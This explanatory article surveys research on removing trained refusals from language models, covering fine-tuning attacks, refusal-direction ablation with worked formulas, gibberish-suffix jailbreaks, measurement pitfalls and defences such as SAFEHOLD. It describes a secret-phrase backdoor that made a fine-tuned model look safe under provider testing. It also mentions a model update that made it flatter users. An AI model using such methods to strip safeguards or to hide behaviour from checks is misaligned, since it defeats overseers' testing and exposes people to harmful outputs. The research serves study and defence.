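# Removing Trained Refusals from AI Models: Fine-Tuning, Refusal-Direction Ablation and Tamper Resistance

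## Trained refusals, external rules and access to a model's weights

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it draws one. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. These refusals are the most studied example of a trained prohibition, a rule against some behaviour that exists only as a tendency the model has learned. Further training or direct edits to the model's internals can weaken or erase that tendency. Since 2023, researchers have published experiments that remove refusals, training methods meant to prevent their removal, and independent tests that defeated many of those methods. Altered models that no longer refuse are publicly available.

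Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Even a small model has several billion. To process text, the computer combines it with the weights through many stages of multiplication and addition. Each stage produces a list of numbers called activations, and the last stage gives the probabilities for the next word. A company can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

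### What refusal training does

Before any refusal training, a model learns to predict the next piece of an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. After this stage, the model continues a text in whatever way seems likely, and it has had little reason to learn to follow instructions or refuse requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common techniques for teaching models to do both.

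In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests together with the answers they want, and for a harmful request the wanted answer is a refusal. For a request x with a wanted answer a, training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower −log p(a | x; θ), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. This quantity is large when the model would almost never write a, and it falls to zero as a becomes certain. Repeated over many examples, these adjustments make the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones. With human feedback, people rate alternative answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they preferred. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also describes Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles, the model critiques and revises its own outputs against them, and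 the critiques are used in further training. Here too, training changes the model's weights, and the written principles are only an input to it.

Training examples cover only a small fraction of the conversations people might have, so developers rely on models to generalize refusal from those examples to other conversations. Models do this unevenly, refusing some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and complying with some harmful requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways.

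Repeating a request shows most plainly that a trained refusal is a matter of probability. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. When they sent each request once, a second language model acting as judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each one 100 times, with the same wording and the software's default randomness, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They call this "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The figure of one half is rough, because it comes from one old, small model and nobody had checked that particular judge against human ratings. The arithmetic is general, though. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K,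 so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. In contrast, a program that compared each request with a fixed list would give the same result every time.

### One request through two designs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that poses as a bank and coaxes customers into typing in their passwords.

When a trained refusal is the only safeguard, a prohibited request goes straight into the model. The model's weights turn the text into activations and then into probabilities for the next word. Because of refusal training, the opening words of a polite refusal get most of the probability. The software usually samples those words, and the model continues the refusal from there. The same kind of computation would produce a poem if the user asked for one. No separate component checks the request, so none could step in if the software sampled the start of a compliant answer instead.

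An external rule module is separate software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions against rules and can block them. One example is *NeMo Guardrails*, an open-source toolkit that Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. An input check first examines the request for the fake bank email, and if it flags the request, the program can send back a stock reply. Otherwise, the model drafts an answer, which the user receives only if it passes an output check. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes the design formally. The model M produces an output y, the guardrail G turns it into y′ = G(y), and a policy function marks the result 1 for acceptable or 0 for blocked. Developers can change an external rule by editing the program, but to change a trained refusal they have to collect new examples or ratings and train the model again.

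A rule enforced outside the model can still depend on learned behavior. The input and output checks in NeMo Guardrails ask a language model to vet the text, though changes to the first model's weights do not affect this vetting. Other modules apply coded constraints, as when an ethical governor vetoes an autonomous system's proposed action because it breaks one. The argument for having some outside check is strongest where a mistake has physical effects. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that when a robot's safety depends only on its model, no external mechanism can stop the model's mistaken decisions from becoming movements.

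Whether an external module is sturdier than a trained refusal depends on who runs the computer. If a provider runs both the model and the module, someone who manages to retrain the model's refusals away still has to get past the module. If that person has the weights on their own computer, they can leave the module switched off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. Only the trained refusal is part of the weights, which is why so much research has gone into making it hard to remove.

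### Three levels of access

Most people can only send prompts to a model, which security researchers call black-box access. They can reword a request, put it in a story, or ask repeatedly, and some services let them adjust how random the answers are. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a refusal. It doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same refusals, and the provider can keep logs, block accounts, add filters or replace the model.

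A customer of a fine-tuning API can also have a model's weights changed. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and businesses use it to teach a model their own tasks and tone. In the service that OpenAI offered in 2023, as Qi and colleagues describe it, the customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends prompts to the copy without seeing its weights. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) classes this as grey-box access, in which customers have only the training options that the provider exposes. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, test the copy and keep its external filters around it, but the change in weights can still change the copy's refusals. Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo,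 then a current OpenAI model, through fine-tuning.

Someone who holds the weights can use any training method for as long as their money and hardware last. They can also alter the activations while the model is running, or edit the weights directly, which the other two groups cannot do. No provider sees their prompts or can take the model back. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made it flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading more than three million times a month. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down harmful copies, which stops many casual users, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

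People usually gain this third level of access because a company has published the model's weights. Publishing has benefits, since it lets researchers without large budgets study the model and speakers of poorly served languages adapt it. Theft would give the same access. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that anyone who stole a leading closed model's weights could remove its safeguards too.

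*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards withstand tampering, uses that word for changes to a model's weights or internal activations that can undermine its safeguards. This includes accidental changes, as when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals in the process.

### Measuring whether refusals are gone

The usual experiment runs the same harmful test requests through a model before and after a change and compares the answers. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. A person can score the answers, but reading them all is slow, so the judge can also be a search for certain phrases or another language model. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and it scored the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5.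 They report the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of requests whose answers received a 5.

The most common summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge. The rate depends heavily on the number of tries allowed at each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks that scored 89% and 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one, so the gap cannot show which method works better.

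The simplest judge looks for stock phrases such as an apology and counts every answer without one as a success. But an answer can avoid these phrases and still be useless, for example because it is gibberish or a villain's monologue with no information in it. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages rare in training data. Across three models and 150 cases, phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge that checked the content gave 2.7%. Of 50 answers they examined from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a fault in a different word-based score, which adds points for alarming vocabulary. A refusal that calls the information "harmful and illegal" scores 30, while a dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0.

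Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared phrase matching with the scores five human raters gave to 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the humans. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal 0 and marks any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The formula rescales both marks to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, so an answer with 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. In its developers' own comparison, StrongREJECT's average score was within about 0.01 of the human average. Hossain and colleagues later used StrongREJECT to measure harmfulness, and the stricter judge that Nguyen and colleagues used was a different language model following StrongREJECT's written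 scoring instructions.

Better judges still make errors, and errors that differ between models can look like a difference in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a model truly answers a share α of harmful requests, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their constructed example, two models both answer half of the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Their paper deals with prompting, but the formula applies to any judge, and a judge's errors are likely to shift when fine-tuning has changed a model's style. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found a similar weakness in judges built from language models, which recognised refusals well but had trouble separating useless output from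 informative harmful answers.

Researchers therefore use more than one measure. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) keeps phrase matching as a refusal score and adds a safety score from a separate classifier. In *INSEP* (2026), a judge model gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether a reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request, and a different model scores harm.

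Tests of tampering also need to check general ability, because careless changes to a model's weights damage it, and a damaged model may stop refusing only because it no longer does anything well. Such a model is little use to someone who wants help with a crime. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main results, they accept only altered models whose score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has fallen by no more than 10% relative to the original. When they dropped this limit, some models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT despite having lost much of their competence. MMLU-Pro does not test the skills a criminal would need, but it is a fair stand-in for overall damage. In 79 to 89% of the cases where it fell by a tenth or more, scores on tests of coding,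 mathematics, conversation and instruction-following fell by as much.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A controlled experiment changes one model in a known way and keeps the requests and the judge the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change. Such an experiment is good evidence that trained refusals can be removed, but weaker evidence about newer or larger models, or about fine-tuning services that have since tightened their checks.

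Claims that a defence works need testing by people who did not invent it, because inventors choose which attacks to try and how hard to try them. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred. Even a defence that survives every attack in a test may fail against others.

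Mathematical arguments can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they rely on assumptions that real models and attackers may not satisfy.

Counts of public models, unlike the evidence above, show whether people outside laboratories actually remove refusals. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. The number of uploads is a poor guide to harm, however, because open-weight models run without central logs, and a download page doesn't show who uses a model or what for.

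## Experiments that remove refusals by fine-tuning

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than twenty cents, removed most of its refusals. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes over the examples. They also fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 2-7B-Chat.

They gave both models their 330 test requests before and after fine-tuning and compared the harmfulness rates. The rate counts only answers with the top score of 5, so vague or partial help doesn't raise it. They repeated this with openly harmful training examples, examples with no toxic content, and ordinary datasets that developers use to make models more helpful.

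### From openly harmful examples to harmless ones

Each openly harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. None of the examples appeared among the test requests, so a high score could not come from memorising the answers. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and using a hundred made little further difference. Llama 2-7B-Chat's rate rose more slowly, to 50.0% after ten examples and about 80% after fifty, though the ten-example run made only five updates to the weights.

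A provider could try to screen out such data, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content. These trained the model to describe itself as an assistant that puts obedience first, and to carry out harmless instructions in that role. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Putting the same self-description in the original models' prompts was not enough to overcome their refusals, so the increase came from the change in weights.

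The ordinary datasets contained everyday questions and instructions with useful answers. Fine-tuning on them unintentionally weakened the refusals, though by much less.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama 2-7B-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
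| 10 examples with no toxic content (highest rate over several lengths of training) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Ordinary instructions about images | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each kind of data had its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

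In both models, every ordinary dataset accidentally weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. More aggressive training of Llama generally weakened refusals more. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against the training that taught it to decline, but they don't decide between these explanations. They give the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safety training to carry over. A company that tests only the tutoring would have no reason to notice that refusals had weakened.

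Other groups reached similar results in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises three of these results. Yang and colleagues removed refusals using roughly a hundred examples and named the technique shadow alignment. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the much larger Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning API.

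### Why a few examples can outweigh thousands

Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo safety training that used thousands or even millions. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, partly explains why. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowers the same loss as instruction tuning, −log p(a | x; θ), except that the target answer a now complies. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so its loss is the sum of −log p over those words.

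To get these probabilities, the model first computes a score z for every word it knows. The probability of the target word t is then

p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the words. Taking the logarithm gives

−log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j e^(z_j).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the target word's score is p_t − 1, where p_t is the target word's probability. With respect to any other word's score, it is that word's probability. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, so it raises the target word's score in proportion to 1 − p_t and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability.

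A training example pushes up the score of its target word with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gives that word. If a model gives a 1% probability to the word that would open a complying answer, an example with that opening pushes with a strength of 0.99, nearly the maximum of 1. If the model already gives the word 90%, the push is only 0.1. The same rule applies to safety training, where the target is a refusal. Once a model refuses with 99% probability, another example of a refusal pushes with a strength of 0.01, so most of the later examples in a long course of safety training add very little.

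A toy case illustrates the imbalance. Suppose an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and each update moves the two scores by exactly the strengths above. Starting from even odds, about 50 updates on refusals bring the probability of "Sorry" to 99%. Three updates on complying answers then lower it to 93%, 68% and 35%. The figures 50 and 3 don't carry over to an actual model, because real training adjusts weights, which many scores share, and training from human feedback uses a different loss. But the example does show why the number of safety examples is a poor measure of how firmly a refusal is fixed.

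The words after an answer's opening usually need less training, because a model that writes fluently already gives high probabilities to the rest of a complying answer once it has begun one. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. If so, a harmful example needs to change only those words.

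That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model can start to refuse and then comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a small open-weight coding model on harmful examples. For 32 test requests, the fine-tuned model still had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of these cases, it began to refuse but then supplied harmful content.

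Examples about one subject can also change a model's answers about another, which the arithmetic does not explain. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the coding model on 300 harmful examples on general subjects, and it then complied with 92 to 98% of the requests in three tests of malicious code. Two sets of 300 examples about harmful code had weaker effects. A likely reason is that refusals on different subjects depend on shared parts of the model, including a single direction in its activations, so weakening refusals for a few requests weakens them for the rest.

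### Whether fine-tuning erases abilities or covers them

All of this assumes that the ability to answer a harmful request is still in the model after safety training. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested that kind of assumption in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They considered whether fine-tuning deletes an unwanted ability, strengthens another ability that takes over, or adds a small transformation on top that changes the output. They found that it usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper.

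Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so researchers built small models whose abilities they knew. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in strings of text, with nearly all of its practice on the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. To see whether it did this, they searched for the few internal units whose removal would best restore the old skill. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting between 5 and 15 units restored the counting of "a", and the new skill declined as the old one returned. The researchers could also read the number of "a"s from the model's activations with a simple linear classifier, called a probe, even when the model's answers no longer gave it.

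They then trained the fine-tuned models on the original task again. In the favourable cases, the old skill came back within 100 to 1,000 updates. In the least favourable case, it took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model first trained on the other task.

Another experiment came a little closer to safety training. Models were trained to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned in several ways to stop writing twists. Some had hardly stopped, which makes their later recovery hard to interpret. But two wrote a twist in only 12% of stories, the same as a comparison model that had never seen one in training. After 30 updates on stories with twists, these two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the comparison model in 31%. After 300 updates, the two models reached 69% and 81%, and the comparison model 44%.

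Applied to safety, the wrapper account treats a refusal as a thin layer over an ability that the model keeps. This would explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, and why the altered model can give competent answers that were not in its fine-tuning examples. It also fits the cases where refusals are lost by accident, since training on an unrelated task could remove the wrapper.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models until they complied with 97 to 98% of the requests in a test of harmful code. They then trained probes on the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later stages of processing, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as well as they did with the original models. So the altered models still contained the information that a request was harmful, although it rarely led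 to a refusal. This doesn't show that the original mechanism survived intact, because they trained new probes for each version of the model.

Other findings count against a strong version of the wrapper account. The models that Jain and colleagues built are tiny, and counting letters is very different from deciding whether to help with a fraud. Even in these models, fine-tuning with larger steps altered the underlying computation in some cases. In the five larger models that Tian and colleagues examined, harmful fine-tuning also rotated the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 54 degrees on average, which is a large change if fine-tuning affects only a thin wrapper. The account therefore works better as a description of what safety training leaves in place than as a claim that later fine-tuning changes almost nothing.

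### Milder data and a single prompt

Research since 2023 has shown that even less conspicuous data can remove refusals. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary examples did limited damage. Guan and colleagues tested whether some ordinary examples do much more damage than others. They took two public collections of everyday instructions and removed entries with malicious or openly harmful wording. From each collection, they then picked the 100 examples that were the strongest outliers for Llama 2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model on those alone.

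On the same test requests and 1-to-5 scale, the original model averaged 1.18. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples, it averaged 1.13 or 1.21, depending on the collection. Fine-tuning on the 100 outliers raised the average to 3.47 and 3.71, about as high as the 3.55 it reached after 100 openly harmful examples. Whole collections had a small effect, with averages of 1.38 and 1.61, in line with the 1.79 and 1.61 that Qi and colleagues had found for the same model. A rare kind of harmless example may thus account for much of the accidental loss of refusals, but the experiment used such examples in concentrated form, so it doesn't show how much they contribute in a normal mixture.

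The models also got worse at general conversation. On a test of this, the original scored 5.40, and the models fine-tuned on outliers scored 3.85 and 3.48. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples led to a similar drop, so the small amount of data is probably the cause. Guan and colleagues point out that users would probably abandon a model trained this way because it does poorly at its intended task.

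Official assessments of deliberate removal agree with academic ones. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, concluded in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards against harmful behaviour, and that the anti-tampering techniques available at the time were insufficient.

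*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, removed refusals with the least training data so far. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours the ones that score well, on 15 models from six families, with between 7 and 20 billion weights. In one version of the experiment, the training data was a single prompt about one comparatively mild kind of harm. This raised the attack success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 13% to 93% on a test with 44 categories of harmful request.

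Training on a single prompt gave the model far more to learn from than one example would, because the model wrote many answers to the prompt and another language model scored each of them. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues supplied ten finished answers and no scores. The single-prompt result shows that an attacker needs hardly any harmful material to start from, which makes it harder to prevent removal by restricting access to harmful datasets. It is weaker evidence about how much computing the removal takes.

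The size of the effect also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, which gives more credit to specific and convincing answers, the same altered model had a success rate of 46%, up from zero. It mostly kept its general abilities. Its score rose from 49% to 55% on a broad knowledge test and from 79% to 82% on school mathematics problems, but fell from 69% to 59% on a test of following instructions. Russinovich and colleagues tested their own method, which is less of a concern than it would be for a defence, because any method that removes refusals counts against a developer's claim that they are hard to remove.

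### What a provider can do during fine-tuning

Customers of a fine-tuning API train the model on the provider's machines. Toh and Jain argue that the provider can therefore detect and reverse an attack made through the API, which a developer cannot do with a downloaded copy. The provider can inspect the customer's training examples, add its own, alter the training itself and test the finished model. Qi and colleagues tried several of these measures on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

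The moderation tools of 2023 were poor at detecting harmful fine-tuning data. OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples. Its general moderation tool flagged 17% of the harmful requests and 21% of the answers, and two tools from other developers did little better. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the top harmfulness score, so a stricter filter was already possible. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and the company may have tightened its checks since. But none of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples without toxic content, and the outliers that Guan and colleagues picked pose the same difficulty. Rejecting all data that can weaken refusals would mean rejecting ordinary business data.

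Adding examples of refusals to the customer's data helped more. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With ten refusals added to the ten obedience examples, it was 13.0% instead of 87.3%. The loss function may explain why so few refusals can have such a large effect. As the harmful examples lower the probability of refusing, each refusal example pushes it back up more strongly, with a strength of 0.9 when the probability is 10%. The method still left every model less safe than it had been before fine-tuning. With ordinary data, adding 500 refusals lowered the rate only modestly, from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

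Testing a model after fine-tuning catches careless customers more reliably than determined ones, who can hide the harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the normal test requests, low enough for it to seem safe, but 63.3% when the researchers added the phrase to the same requests.

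The provider's most distinctive power is to change what the training optimises. Tian and colleagues built a defence of this kind, SAFEHOLD. Before any customer data arrives, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. It also records the probabilities that the original model gives to every possible first word of its answer to each request. During fine-tuning, every update then lowers a sum of three terms:

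L = L_customer + λ·L_first + λ_c·L_refusal.

L_customer is the usual loss on the customer's examples. L_first grows as the first-word probabilities for the eight requests drift away from the recorded ones. L_refusal is the average of −log p over all the words of the standard refusal, so it grows when any part of that refusal, including the later words, becomes less likely. The constants λ and λ_c set the weights of the two safety terms. These terms apply to every update, so the provider doesn't need to identify which of the customer's examples are harmful.

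Tian and colleagues tested SAFEHOLD on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuning each on 300 harmful examples and then giving it three sets of requests for malicious code. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 95.08% without a defence, 47.37% with the best of five earlier defences they also tested, and 23.05% with SAFEHOLD. Both of SAFEHOLD's safety terms contributed, since the rate was 71.91% with the first-word term alone and 43.34% with the refusal term alone. The higher rate with the first-word term alone fits the finding that a model can open with a refusal and still comply.

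Before any fine-tuning, the models had complied with 52.03% of the same requests, so SAFEHOLD made them refuse requests for malicious code more often than their developers' safety training had. These rates also use a looser definition of success than those of Qi and colleagues. The judge used a similar scale from 1 to 5 but counted any score of 3 or more as a success, which includes answers that engage with a harmful request without fulfilling it.

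The defended models kept their ordinary skills, at least on the tests used. On average they solved 48.41% of a standard set of programming problems, against 41.95% for the originals, and refused only 2.73% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The undefended models refused 58.95% of those harmless requests, which is hard to explain because they complied with almost every request for malicious code. A general loss of refusals should have lowered that figure, so other researchers ought to repeat the measurement before anyone relies on the comparison.

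The results behind the averages also varied widely between models. SAFEHOLD brought Llama 3.2-3B down to between 6 and 16% on the three tests, but Mistral-7B stayed between 32 and 45%. Tian and colleagues tested no closed models, which most commercial fine-tuning services offer. Their main experiments used a single collection of openly harmful examples. A customer who knew about the defence could upload data designed to get round it, such as the secret-phrase data that defeats ordinary testing.

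SAFEHOLD also works only when the provider runs the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights chooses their own training objective and would have no reason to include the two safety terms.

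## Experiments on the refusal direction inside a model

Fine-tuning removes refusals without anyone needing to know how the model produces them. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, looked for the part of a model's activations that makes it refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that they could switch refusal off or on in 13 open-weight chat models by changing the activations along one direction. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

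### Directions in a model's activations

In Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, these numbers give a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and a direction in that space is like a compass bearing. Researchers had already found directions that track abstract properties of a text, such as its sentiment or whether a statement is true. The more of the property a text has, the further its activation lies along that direction.

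To find a candidate direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a model. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests).

Dividing d by its length gives r, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Averaging cancels most of the differences between requests within a set, such as their subjects, and leaves the differences between the two sets. But it doesn't show which of those differences causes refusals. If the harmful requests also happened to be shorter, d would partly reflect length. The difference in means is therefore only a candidate for the refusal direction, and it has to be tested by changing the activations and observing what the model does.

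Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x).

Here r·x is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. It measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference d is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (5, 0), the dot product with r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) gives x' = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of r with x' is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so x' has no component along r. An activation that already has no component along r, such as (4, −3), doesn't change.

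In this example, ablation flattens a plane into a line, removing one of its two dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B, it removes only one of 3,584, which helps explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly all its other abilities.

The opposite operation adds d to an activation. In the example, it moves the harmless average (1, 1) to the harmful average (4, 5).

### Switching refusals off and on

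Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests, and the unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Removing r throughout the model sharply reduced refusals, and a separate classifier marked many of the answers as unsafe. When they added d while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

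On this basis, they call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because the models mostly stop refusing without it and refuse harmless requests when it is added. They use both terms more loosely than in logic. Some models still refused some harmful requests after the removal, and adding the direction works only because the rest of the model can write the refusal. The two tests also don't rule out other directions with a similar effect.

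The tests also don't settle what the direction represents. Detecting that a request is harmful and refusing it might be separate steps in a model, and the direction could belong to either. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes what it does, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Later evidence suggests that models still detect harm after refusals are removed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), probes for moral content were 100% accurate on three models before and after one refusal direction was removed. Tian and colleagues found much the same after harmful fine-tuning.

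The direction also helps explain one kind of jailbreak, in which a user adds certain strings of apparent gibberish after a harmful request and the model complies. Arditi and colleagues tested one such string on Qwen 1.8B, a small Alibaba model, using 128 requests that the model normally refuses. The activations for the requests alone lay far along the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length made little difference. With the gibberish string, the activations looked like those of harmless requests.

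They traced this to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction. Attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and these eight normally draw on the words of the request. With the string in place, the heads drew mostly on the string. This analysis covers one model and one string, but it suggests that a jailbreak typed by a user and a change made inside the model can work by suppressing the same signal.

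### How many harmful requests get answers

Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent by applying the same projection to them, and the altered model then behaves just as it does under ablation. Arditi and colleagues compared the removal with other attacks using HarmBench, a standard test in which a classifier judges the answers to 159 harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success rate, unaltered | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
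|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it in place the 70B model still refused almost everything. Qwen's default is minimal and made little difference. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

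The column without a system prompt matters more for judging open-weight models, because someone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out its system prompt. Without one, the altered models answered between 61 and 80% of the requests, so they had not lost refusal completely.

The comparison with other attacks used the default prompts. A method that searches for a new gibberish string for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B. Removing the direction did worse on Llama 2 7B and about as well on Qwen 7B, even though it is one change that applies to every request.

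Removing the refusal direction also requires less than fine-tuning does, because it involves no further training and no examples of harmful answers, only requests. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5, while Lermen and colleagues had spent $200 or less on fine-tuning a model of that size.

### One direction or several

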